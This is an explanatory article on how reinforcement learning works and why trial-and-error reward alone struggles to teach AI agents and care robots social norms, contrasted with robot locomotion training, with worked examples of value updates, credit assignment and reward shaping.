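# Trial-and-error reinforcement learning and its limits for teaching AI agents social norms

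## What trial-and-error learning is and what a social norm is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by acting. The agent receives a numerical reward after its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Engineers have taught robots to walk this way. A social norm is, roughly, a rule about what to do in a given context that most members of a community follow and demand that others follow. For example, a care robot that can already walk down a nursing home corridor with a glass of water must still learn when it may enter a resident's room. The answer may depend on whether the door is open, ajar or closed, whether the resident is asleep, dressing or on the phone, and whether the day or night staff are on duty.

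*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar rules, opens with a similar case. A newcomer to a care home has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks, and nobody has written any of it down. In *Learning How to Behave*, a survey of moral competence in robots, Malle and Scheutz judge it impossible to program the vast network of human norms in advance, so a robot has to learn at least some of them. Researchers disagree about what it should learn them from.

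### How an agent learns from reward

In RL, the state is everything about the present moment that the robot's choice can depend on: the door is closed, the resident is inside, the robot is holding a glass, and it is ten past seven. An action is something the robot can do next, such as knock and wait, or walk straight in. The reward is a number the robot receives after the action, and somebody has to decide where that number comes from. A designer might write a rule that awards 10 points for a delivered glass, or give the residents a button to press. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the kitchen to the bedside.

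Knocking earns nothing by itself, so a robot that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to knock. RL agents therefore try to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes with the next action, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

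Many RL methods keep a running estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. This estimate is the action's value, and after every step the agent nudges it towards what has just happened. In Q-learning, a standard method, the update is:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

Here α, the learning rate, sets how much each update changes the value. Suppose that at the closed door the robot values walking in at 4.0 and knocking at 4.2. A policy that always chose the higher value would knock. But RL agents sometimes try an action they rate lower, because otherwise they couldn't find out that the rating was wrong, and this time the robot walks in. It gets no reward for that step, but it is now in the room, where the best action, handing over the glass, has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new value of walking in is 4.0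 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4.0) = 4.5. That is higher than the value of knocking, so from the next evening on the robot will prefer to walk in.

If the resident is startled and protests, and some part of the system turns the protest into a reward of −8, the same update gives 4.0 + 0.1 × (−8 + 9 − 4.0) = 3.7, and the robot keeps knocking. This happens only if the robot receives the −8 at that step. If the resident keeps quiet, or complains to a nurse the next morning, the robot's estimate is still 4.5.

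Trial-and-error learning, in the strict sense, is reinforcement learning in which the agent learns only from the rewards and penalties that its own actions bring. The robot at the door learns this way. It doesn't learn from what the nurses do at the same door, and nobody tells it to knock.

### Two accounts of what a norm is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that others follow it too (normative demand). The instruction need not be spoken, and the paper's submitted draft allows for a self-instruction that moves a person to act without anyone else's prompting.

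Under this definition, an agent represents a norm only if it knows that both conditions hold, and it complies only if it also tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A robot that knocks because walking in has a value of 3.7, which makes knocking the better choice, does not meet this standard. It has no information about whether anyone else knocks or would mind if the robot didn't.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, start from enforcement instead, asking how a community can keep order without a central authority to punish offenders. They argue that ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations, and that this works only if a shared scheme settles which conduct is punishable. Their subject is law, but the idea also applies to norms. Li and colleagues build on it by defining a norm as a public classification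 of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions (disapproval or punishment in response to a violation).

The two accounts agree on most everyday norms but differ on norms that nobody ever has to enforce. Malle, Bello and Scheutz grant that violations often lead to criticism, isolation or punishment, but they deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition. Their reason is that some community may have a norm that has never needed a sanction to uphold it, and it would still be a norm. An example would be knocking in a nursing home where all the staff have always knocked and no one has ever had to object.

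This matters for a learner. If sanctions are part of what a norm is, then breaking a norm tends to produce the very signal that RL needs. The newcomer's reward in NormGym shows how neatly the pieces fit:

R = R_task − λω

R_task is the reward for doing the task, ω is 1 if the community has just sanctioned the newcomer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. An agent that maximises its return under this equation has a reason to find out what the community forbids, which is the starting point of the case for learning norms from reward. But if norms can exist without sanctions, a robot could break one every evening and ω would stay at 0, perhaps because the residents are too polite to scold a machine. The enforcement account also has a complication. Effective punishment deters violations, so a newcomer to a community that keeps its norms well will see few sanctions apart from those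 it brings on itself.

### Habits, preferences and values

Not all regular behaviour is norm-following, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz show with two examples from a coffee shop. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference, because no customer insists that the others take it too. Queuing to order is a norm, because customers expect it of one another. In both cases many customers do the same thing, so the two would look alike to someone who watched only the behaviour. Collective habits are not norms either, because people don't demand them of each other. Most of the nurses may take the lift, but nobody would reproach a colleague for using the stairs.

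Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity apply to many actions in many settings, while a norm specifies an action and a context. Respect for privacy, for example, is a value, but the robot could not work out from that value alone how long to wait at a closed door. It would need a norm such as "Knock at a closed door and wait for an answer."

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, repeat the coffee examples and apply the distinction to RL. They argue that an agent's reward function does not separate other people's personal preferences from community norms unless a designer builds in something further. If one resident likes the curtains open, another hates it when the robot comes in unannounced, and both press the same button to express displeasure, the robot receives two penalties of the same kind. It can't tell from them that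 the first concerns one resident's preference, while the second may reflect a rule that applies at every door in the building.

Some norms also have no purpose that an outsider could work out. A silly rule is a norm that a community enforces even though following it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can learn such rules, gives dress codes and greeting rituals as examples. A robot could reason perfectly about harm and benefit and still never work out the right greeting. It would need what both research groups call normative competence, the ability to work out which rules a community enforces and adjust its behaviour to them.

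### Context, demand, prevalence and conflict

Norms depend heavily on context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz report that when they asked people what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. That figure covers only prescriptions and is probably a little high. In a similar experiment by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 80 people each saw four of eight pictures and had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) came up for only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 prohibitions.

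The lists also call for caution because people typed whatever came to mind, and a norm that nobody typed may still apply. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, tested permissions both by free listing and by direct question. When participants listed what one may do, only 5 of the 56 leading answers appeared in more than one of the eight scenes. When asked whether a named action was allowed in a scene, participants accepted 97% of the scene's own actions and 66% of actions taken from other scenes. Most permissions therefore carried over, but about a third did not. If something similar holds between rooms, what the robot learned at the first door will often be right at the next, which will lead the robot to rely on it even when it is wrong.

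A trial-and-error learner needs more trials when the right action depends on context. The simplest form of Q-learning stores a separate row of values for each state, so learning about closed doors changes nothing in the row for open ones. A neural network can generalise from one to the other, but it needs some basis for distinguishing the differences that matter. For example, the time of day might matter a great deal at a bedroom door but not at all at a linen cupboard.

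Norms vary in how strongly they demand or forbid an action. English speakers can say that an action is suggested or required, frowned upon or forbidden, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that people largely agree on how to rank such terms. Malle, Rosen and colleagues represent a norm as N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. In a community S and a context C, the action A has a force D_f, which on one version of the scale runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for mere permission to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the extent to which the community actually obeys. Entering without knocking might have a force of −0.7 on an ordinary afternoon and near 0 when the resident has rung for help. The robot's 3.7 instead combines the force of the norm, the chance that anyone will react and the value of a delivered glass of water in one number.

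Prevalence varies as well. For the eight prescriptions or prohibitions that people named most often in a scene, Malle, Bello and Scheutz give rates from 94% to 21%, though these reflect agreement among the people asked, not observed conduct. Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. While a norm is changing, people may still demand behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice. They may also follow a weakly demanded norm almost without exception because doing so benefits them. A robot that judged demand by counting what the staff do would underestimate the demand for a fading courtesy that the older residents still insist on.

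Finally, norms sometimes conflict. Sarathy and colleagues describe someone whose phone rings in a library. The person answers, whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, which respects both the expectation that people answer calls and the ban on phone conversations there. Sometimes, though, every available action breaks some norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz would then have the agent break the norm that people demand less strongly. A robot that hears a heavy fall behind a closed door should go in without waiting for an answer. To learn this by trial and error, it would need experience of residents falling, including some occasions when it knocked and waited outside.

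### The argument against relying on trial and error alone

A robot in a nursing home has other things to learn from besides its own rewards. Demonstration is behaviour of others from which an agent learns what to do, as when the robot watches the nurses knock. Instruction, as a way of teaching, is a norm or the correct action stated to the agent in words or symbols, as on a sign that asks visitors to knock. The argument for using them runs as follows:

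1. Trial and error works where errors are cheap and feedback is prompt, frequent and about the act.
2. Feedback on norms usually lacks these features.
3. Demonstration and instruction supply what is missing.

Therefore norm learning should not rest on trial and error alone.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz come close to this position. They accept that an RL agent could learn appropriate actions for specific contexts if trustworthy members of the community gave it feedback. But they object to how the agent would have to collect that feedback, because they do not want learning agents to "experiment" in social environments. A simulated robot learning to walk can fall over thousands of times without hurting anyone, but a robot learning norms among people might upset a resident by walking in on them half-dressed. Training in a virtual world would avoid this, but they suspect that building a realistic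 enough world may be as hard as building the norms into the agent from the start. They made that judgement in 2019, and better simulators could overturn it.

Wynn and colleagues observe that nobody gets praised for standing in line, because everyone takes compliance for granted. Disapproval is more common but often hard to read. Drawing on earlier research in sociology and psychology, they note that people tend to sanction through silence, avoidance, withdrawal of cooperation or exclusion, none of which indicates which rule the offender broke. A learner may therefore never receive the −8 in the value update, or may receive it without being able to tell what it was for.

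A community that marked every violation immediately and publicly would give a trial-and-error learner nearly all the feedback it needs. NormGym works this way. A red cross appears on the offender at the same step as the offence, and Li and colleagues list this as one way their test is simpler than real life. An RL agent that failed there would therefore be failing under favourable conditions. Success would show that reward can teach a norm when sanctions are clear, but it would leave open how often real sanctions are clear enough.

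The claim about demonstration and instruction could also be wrong. People who obey a prohibition often do nothing that an observer could notice, and a sign on a door does not cover every situation that will come up behind it. If demonstration and instruction miss the same cases that trial and error misses, adding them would help the robot little.

The conclusion leaves room for reward. Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend a hybrid: designers give the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for its role, and the robot then revises the set through instruction, observation, and people's approval and disapproval. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems together with human institutions, makes the much stronger claim that agents using methods such as multi-agent RL, in which several agents learn from reward side by side, cannot recognise existing norms. The three-step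 argument does not depend on that claim. Someone who thinks reward is enough could answer the argument by showing that real sanctions are more frequent and clearer than these researchers suppose. They could also answer that a designer can turn demonstrations and instructions into rewards, for instance by scoring the robot on how closely it matches what the nurses do. That might well work, but the robot would then be learning from the nurses' behaviour as well as from the results of its own.

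## Immediate feedback: how robots learn to walk

The first premise of that argument, about where trial and error works, is based largely on skills like walking. A robot learning to walk gets a score many times a second, based on what its body has just done. It can also fall as often as it needs to, because it usually does nearly all of its falling in a simulator.

### One training run

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk at a commanded speed over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once, all controlled by the same policy.

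Fifty times a second, the policy receives each copy's state: how fast the body is moving and turning, which way is down, the position and speed of every joint, the previous action, and 108 measurements of the ground around it. It outputs a target position for each joint, which a simple controller converts into motor torques. The simulator then calculates where the robot will be a fiftieth of a second later, and a formula turns the result into a reward.

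After 24 of these steps, about half a second of walking, the 4,096 copies have produced 98,304 steps of experience, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. A second neural network, the critic, predicts the return from each state, and the algorithm compares this prediction with what happened. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and those that turned out worse less probable, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The copies then continue walking with the new policy.

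A copy whose body hits the ground immediately returns to a starting position. Copies that cross their patch of terrain move to a harder one, and those that cover less than half the commanded distance return to an easier one. On stairs, the steps grow from 5 to 20 centimetres as the difficulty increases. The run takes 1,500 updates and less than 20 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and gives the copies about 34 days of combined practice.

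A policy that fitted the simulator too closely might fail on a real floor, so Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction between simulated robots, added noise to their sensor readings and shoved them every ten seconds. They then loaded the finished policy onto a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs without any further learning. However, the real robot's map of the ground was much less accurate than the simulated one, so the researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

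### A reward at every step

The reward in this training run is a weighted sum of nine terms. Five of them are enough to show how it works:

r = exp(−(v* − v)² / 0.25) − 4u² − 0.05w² − 0.00002T − 0.25A

Here v* is the commanded forward speed and v is the actual speed, so the first term is 1 when they match and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge. The body moves vertically at speed u and tips at w radians per second. T is the sum of the squared joint torques, a rough stand-in for energy use. A is the sum of the squared speeds at which the joint targets change, which is high when the robot moves jerkily.

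The weights come from Rudin and colleagues, but the two steps below are invented. In both, the robot is commanded to move at 1 metre per second. It is walking steadily in the good step and has stumbled in the bad one.

| Term | Good step | Reward | Bad step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (v) | 0.9 m/s | +0.96 | 0.3 m/s | +0.14 |
| Vertical speed (u) | 0.1 m/s | −0.04 | 0.5 m/s | −1.00 |
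| Tipping (w) | 0.4 rad/s | −0.01 | 2 rad/s | −0.20 |
| Torque (T) | 5,000 | −0.10 | 20,000 | −0.40 |
| Jerkiness (A) | 0.4 | −0.10 | 4 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.71** | | **−2.46** |

(The published reward also multiplies every term by the length of the time step, which scales all the totals equally.)

The robot receives only the total reward, so a single stumble isn't enough to determine whether the problem was tipping or jerky joints. But thousands of other copies are stumbling in slightly different ways at the same time, and each receives its own total within a fiftieth of a second. The training update uses the differences between the copies to improve how the robot walks.

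### From hours to under a minute

Rudin and colleagues list earlier four-legged robots that took 12 to 120 hours to train to walk. Their own robot took under 20 minutes, or under four minutes for flat ground only.

A year later, in *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot on the ground instead of in a simulator, updating its policy between actions. At first it shuffled backwards. After five minutes it was inching forward, after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and within about 20 minutes it could walk. It did this on foam tiles, a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a deep layer of bark. When it fell, a separate policy stood it up again.

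Two-legged robots are harder to balance, but they have caught up. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, and ran the policies on two real robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In November 2026, Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, reduced the time further. They reached a standard target for the G1 in 2.5 minutes on one data-centre GPU and 0.77 minutes on four, not counting start-up. So far they have done this only in simulation.

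The method combines trial and error with a learned model of how the robot's body responds to actions. It simulates the policy in that model and calculates directly which change to the policy would raise the reward. This works because the reward is a known formula that the computer can differentiate. Somebody would first have to write such a formula for a resident's annoyance at a robot in the doorway.

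Walking also requires very little foresight. Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.97 suited simple walking. At 50 steps a second, this makes a reward one second away count for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. Bohlinger and Peters's robots learned to walk with one second of look-ahead and no estimate of later rewards, although with two-thirds of a second they did not learn to avoid falls. At 50 steps a second, a complaint that reaches the care robot twelve hours after it barged in would come about two million steps after the action.

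Race results give some idea of how well humanoid robots now move. In August 2026, one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). That is faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, though the robot then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over. The winning time in the half-marathon was 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year earlier, only six teams had finished, each in more than two and a half hours. Better motors and joints presumably account for part of the improvement.

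Trial and error can also find solutions that a robot's designers did not think of. The robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final with its hands held up near its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), Han Gang, an engineer at the company that built it, explained that the team had planned a human-style arm swing. The robot settled on the raised-hands posture while training in simulation with continuous rewards. This posture turned out to spare the shoulder joints, which overheat when the arms swing fast.

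### What a fall should cost

In *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a simulated robot learned to walk more slowly when falls were penalised more heavily. They recorded the paths of 75 infants at free play, joined them into five routes and had the robot, a 57-centimetre humanoid, practise on one route at a time. The penalty for a fall was 0, 2.5, 5 (the usual value in earlier work), 10 or 500. Each of the 12,500 simulations ended with an hour's test on either the practice route or one of the other four.

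The robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest and improved most, on familiar and unfamiliar routes alike, even though the improvement score deducted the usual 5 points for every fall. The robots trained with the penalty of 500 did worst. Lower penalties generally helped more on the unfamiliar routes. Ossmy and colleagues connect this with how infants learn. Infants fall about 17 times an hour, rarely cry and are back at play within two seconds, so falling doesn't discourage them from practising.

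The experiment was narrow in scope. The robot could already walk slowly when training began, and learning only adjusted 24 settings of a ready-made walking program. More importantly, "no penalty" for falling meant no extra penalty. The reward depended on distance and time, so a fall still lowered the reward because a robot on the floor gets no closer to its destination.

A walking robot still has good reasons to stay upright when the penalty for falls is set to zero, because falling loses it time. Social norms differ because a care robot that walks in without knocking loses no time, so only a penalty would stop it. Without that penalty, training would teach the robot to be rude.

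Ossmy and colleagues suggest that their result extends to social interaction, one of the skills they think children learn best when mistakes have minor consequences. They point out that infants' social gaffes are trivial, and that higher social penalties later in life can interfere with learning. Their simulations didn't test this. If they are right, a community that wanted a robot to learn by trial and error would have to be as patient with it as with a toddler, while still letting it know when it had done something wrong. Some residents might manage that, but a resident who woke up to find a robot beside the bed probably wouldn't.

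### Why the same method is harder to use with people

Walking is well suited to trial and error for several reasons. Errors do little harm, and even Smith and colleagues' real robot could fall, get up and carry on. After each failure, the robot can start again from the same position as though it had never failed. The simulator is also accurate enough for what the robot learns there to work in the real world, partly because engineers correct its inaccuracies. For example, ANYmal's motors were too complicated to model by hand, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to imitate them. Finally, scoring is consistent, so the same stumble earns the same penalty on the first attempt and the millionth, whereas a resident may object on Tuesday to something they let pass on Monday.

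Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* that RL is effective only if exploring and recovering from errors are both "fast and cheap", which is why researchers usually rely on simulators. Suitable simulators are often unavailable for interaction with people, because existing ones fail to capture how complex and unpredictable human behaviour is. The robot must then practise on real people, and some of its errors cannot be undone. For example, someone who loses trust in a robot after it behaves badly may never regain it.

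One research team concludes that a social robot has to behave acceptably from its first interaction and learn from few examples, and that classical reinforcement learning does neither. In their system, a human teacher chooses the robot's actions at first. The robot gradually begins to suggest actions, which the teacher can cancel before they happen. They used this system with 25 children to train a robot tutor for a game about food chains, and the robot then ran alone with another 25. It timed its prompts much as the teacher had, though it used a different mix of prompts. Children learned no more with the supervised or autonomous robot than with one that only gave instructions at the start. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn a teacher's way of prompting safely and quickly, but not that the prompting helped the children learn.

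Simulators and methods for safe exploration have improved since 2019. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) still count social conventions among the things that simulation alone cannot fully reproduce, since they differ from place to place, and warn that needless exploration near pedestrians may cause discomfort or danger. They freeze a policy that already gets through crowds and let RL choose only among the actions that policy can produce. In two of four simulated scenarios, the robot lost almost no performance while learning, and in the other two it lost a little. This weakens Senft and colleagues' objection, which is strongest against a robot that learns from scratch. However, when Nagahisa and colleagues moved to a physical robot, they used virtual pedestrians.

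### What engineers put into the reward

Walking robots, like social robots, need human help to learn. Rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, covering things such as posture and foot placement. Seo and colleagues cut this to fewer than ten, but kept penalties for crossing the feet and for leaning too far. Rudin and colleagues had to adjust their reward weights to stop robots from dragging their legs, and when they moved to a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

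Engineers also get rewards wrong. Smith and colleagues first measured forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, where a fall can count as fast forward motion, and the robot learned to dive onto its head. The mistake was easy to notice, and they corrected it by measuring speed along the ground. A badly written reward for politeness might take much longer to notice, since the robot would look competent and only the people around it would know something was wrong.

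Many recent humanoids also learn from human examples. Seo and colleagues trained a G1 to dance and lift boxes by rewarding it for matching recorded human movement. Bohlinger and Peters trained one policy in 0.86 minutes to follow 40 clips, about two and a half hours of human motion. The recording supplies a target at every step, so the robot only has to learn how to perform the movement with its own body. Demonstration has therefore become useful even in the field where trial and error works best.

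### Robots that keep to one side

Some robots learn social norms from reward, including how much distance to keep from people and which side to pass them on. This suggests that RL can teach more than physical skills.

Chen, Everett and colleagues observed in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that it is difficult to specify how people walk around each other but easy to specify what counts as a violation. To teach a robot to keep right, they gave it a small penalty at every step in which someone was coming towards it, between one and four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. They defined similar zones for crossing and overtaking. In simulated encounters between two agents, the robot passed on the correct side 98% of the time and followed the rules for crossing and overtaking 85% and 83% of the time. A robot trained with mirror-image zones kept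 left just as reliably. Following the rules increased the delay in reaching the goal by about 20%.

In the control condition, which had the task reward but no penalty zones, the robot still developed a convention, but not one that people use. It passed on the right in 90% of encounters and also tended to overtake on the right, which mixes the conventions of right-handed and left-handed countries.

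Chen and colleagues then ran a real robotic vehicle through a campus building ten times at walking pace, among students and tourists who were not part of the experiment. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it. The robot generally followed the norms, including keeping right, and the safety driver never had to step in.

Newer systems use the same approach with more detailed formulas. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon surround each simulated person with a field of discomfort, based on the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space, and penalise the robot at each step for moving deeper into it. This improved the robot's scores for distance and smoothness. They note that if a reward leaves comfort out, training will improve comfort only indirectly, if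 at all. In *SINRL* (2025), the reward nominally comes from the people near the robot, but each person's reward is also a formula, which penalises the robot for moving at a different speed from that person and for entering their personal space.

In all of these cases, the designers knew the norm before training began. They knew that North Americans keep right, or looked up how close is too close, and turned this into a number that the robot receives at every step. The robot then gets the same kind of feedback on the norm as on balance, and RL handles both about equally well. Nagahisa and colleagues' robot can switch from keeping right to keeping left, but only if someone changes the condition that triggers its penalty of 0.25. It would not learn from pedestrians' reactions that it had entered a country with the other rule.

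A designer can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), an experiment on people meeting a robot in a hallway, found a clear convention, with 69% of encounters ending on the same side. But following the convention did not make encounters go better. Robots that did not signal a side early mostly ended up on the conventional one, because the person chose, and people rated these robots lowest. A robot that picked a side at random and signalled it early broke the convention about half the time, yet people coordinated with it better. A per-step reward for keeping to the usual side would have favoured the robots that people rated lowest.

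## Sparse and delayed feedback: finding a reward and knowing what earned it

Rudin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that gets a score fifty times a second. A care robot learning when to knock might go a week without a reaction from anyone, and the reaction might come hours after the act that provoked it. Its reward is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and delayed, meaning it arrives many actions after the one that earned it.

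Sparse and delayed rewards cause different problems. If rewards are sparse, an agent may never find one, which is a problem of exploration. Delayed rewards can make it hard to work out which earlier action to repeat or avoid, even when the agent receives plenty of them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes exploration from credit assignment with a task in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door with it and collect a reward on the other side. Until the agent has done all this once by luck, it has an exploration problem, because it has no reward to learn from. If it has succeeded several times and still ignores keys, the problem is credit assignment. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows how many successes a given method needs. Common algorithms often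 learn little from a few isolated successes, and they do much better when training replays those successes more often.

An agent learning norms usually has to discover a penalty. The care robot easily finds its task reward by walking straight in with the water, but it learns that people object only if it breaks the norm in front of someone who reacts. If it happened to knock every evening, it would never learn that knocking was required.

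### The combination lock

The standard example of hard exploration is a combination lock. Suppose the lock has 20 steps and the agent presses one of two buttons at each step. It gets a reward of 1 if all 20 presses are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, and every extra step doubles the average number of episodes needed. Now suppose a light shows after each press whether it was right. With only two buttons, a wrong press reveals the right one, so the agent makes at most 20 wrong presses before it knows the whole code.

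RL agents usually explore by occasionally trying an action they rate lower, which is how the care robot first came to walk in. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that this works tolerably when each choice earns its own reward, but that on the lock the losses grow exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that adjust a neural network directly have the same difficulty, because attempts that all score 0 give them no difference to learn from. In the lock-like tasks of *Curious Explorer* (2021), the estimated direction of improvement under random exploration is zero.

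Whether an agent finds a reward also depends on what it can observe. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) gave two agents with the same learning algorithm a ten-step lock to open. A wrong press sent the agent back to the start, and it lost a point for every step. The first agent could see its current position and learned the code within 30,000 steps. The second saw only the list of its past presses and had not opened the lock after 800,000. The first agent had ten situations to learn about, while the second faced a new one for every possible sequence of presses. A care robot may well be more like the second agent, since its sensors don't show whether a resident is still annoyed about something that happened the day before.

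### How little one reward conveys

Even when a reward arrives, it carries little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of low-compute ways to adjust language models, compares learning from example text with learning from one score per episode. Example text gives the model the right answer at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the information grows with the length of the text. The score provides roughly one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, however long the episode was. With thousands of tokens in an episode, RL gets about a thousand times less information per token.

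In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 5.3 million episodes, or 5.3 million bits by the same estimate. In line with this argument, Thinking Machines found that RL worked as well when it could adjust only a tiny add-on to the model as when it could adjust the whole model.

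A yes-or-no reward carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. On the 20-step lock, a failed episode rules out just one of more than a million codes, and the average episode yields about 0.00002 bits. The light yields one bit per press, and the whole code is 20 bits. A norm that people rarely enforce resembles the lock without the light, because most episodes end the same way whether or not the robot behaved well.

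### Fifty violations for one norm

Credit assignment also takes repeated experience, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one violation in ten brings a sanction, and a care robot is scolded the tenth time it walks in without knocking. The robot has also done ten innocent things that evening, such as switching on a lamp and moving a chair, so it has eleven actions that might explain the scolding. Suppose also that each innocent action has a one-half chance of occurring before any given later sanction. If the robot rules out every action that was absent before a sanction, each new sanction eliminates, on average, half of the remaining innocent actions.

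| Sanctions | Violations so far (average) | Innocent suspects left (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.6 |

After about 50 violations, the robot has narrowed the list to the real offence and an average of 0.6 false suspects. There is still a 48% chance that at least one false suspect remains. Getting that chance below 5% takes nine sanctions, or about 90 violations, for one norm in one context.

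The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every violation brought a sanction, the robot would need only five violations instead of 50. But care robots have routines, so each innocent action might come before 90% of sanctions instead of half, and the robot would then need about 280 violations to shorten its list as much. A better learner could need fewer by also using the evenings without sanctions, since an action that the robot performs constantly without complaint is probably harmless. However, nine in ten violations also pass without complaint, so the robot could rule out innocent actions only slowly this way. The example also leaves out sanctions for other offences, which would make the robot remove the action it is trying to identify from its list.

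The robot could avoid the problem by giving up all eleven actions after the first scolding. It would then offend nobody, but it would also stop doing useful things such as switching on lamps.

Most RL algorithms give an action more credit the closer it came to the reward. According to the credit assignment survey, this rewards or punishes actions that did not cause the outcome. A common method, the eligibility trace, gives each action a weight that shrinks with every step. If the weight falls by a tenth per step, an action ten steps back keeps 35% of its original weight, and an action a hundred steps back keeps 0.003%. If a resident complains the next morning and the robot receives the penalty while folding towels, it mostly learns to avoid folding towels.

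### What the standard remedies require

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards that guide an agent before it reaches the goal, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards indefinitely instead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 10 points for handing over the glass, walking straight in is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Knocking first takes one more step and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If a designer adds 5 points for every knock to teach the robot to knock, knocking once and then going in is worth 13.1. But knocking forever is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, so the robot would keep knocking and never deliver the glass.

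Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which indicates how promising the state is, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward, F, gives the agent a bonus when it moves to a more promising state and takes the bonus away when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding F never changes which policy is best. Other added rewards may change it, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule that out.

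Because of that guarantee, shaping can speed up the learning of a norm that the reward already contains, but it can't add one. Suppose that the state "has just knocked" has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. Knocking now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Going in afterwards subtracts 5, which is also 4.5 once discounted by a step. The two cancel, so knocking is still worth 8.1 and the robot still walks straight in. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the general result that shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, whatever the potential and however wrong it is. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the guarantee holds in modern training systems only under certain conditions, for example on how they rescale rewards and reuse old experience.

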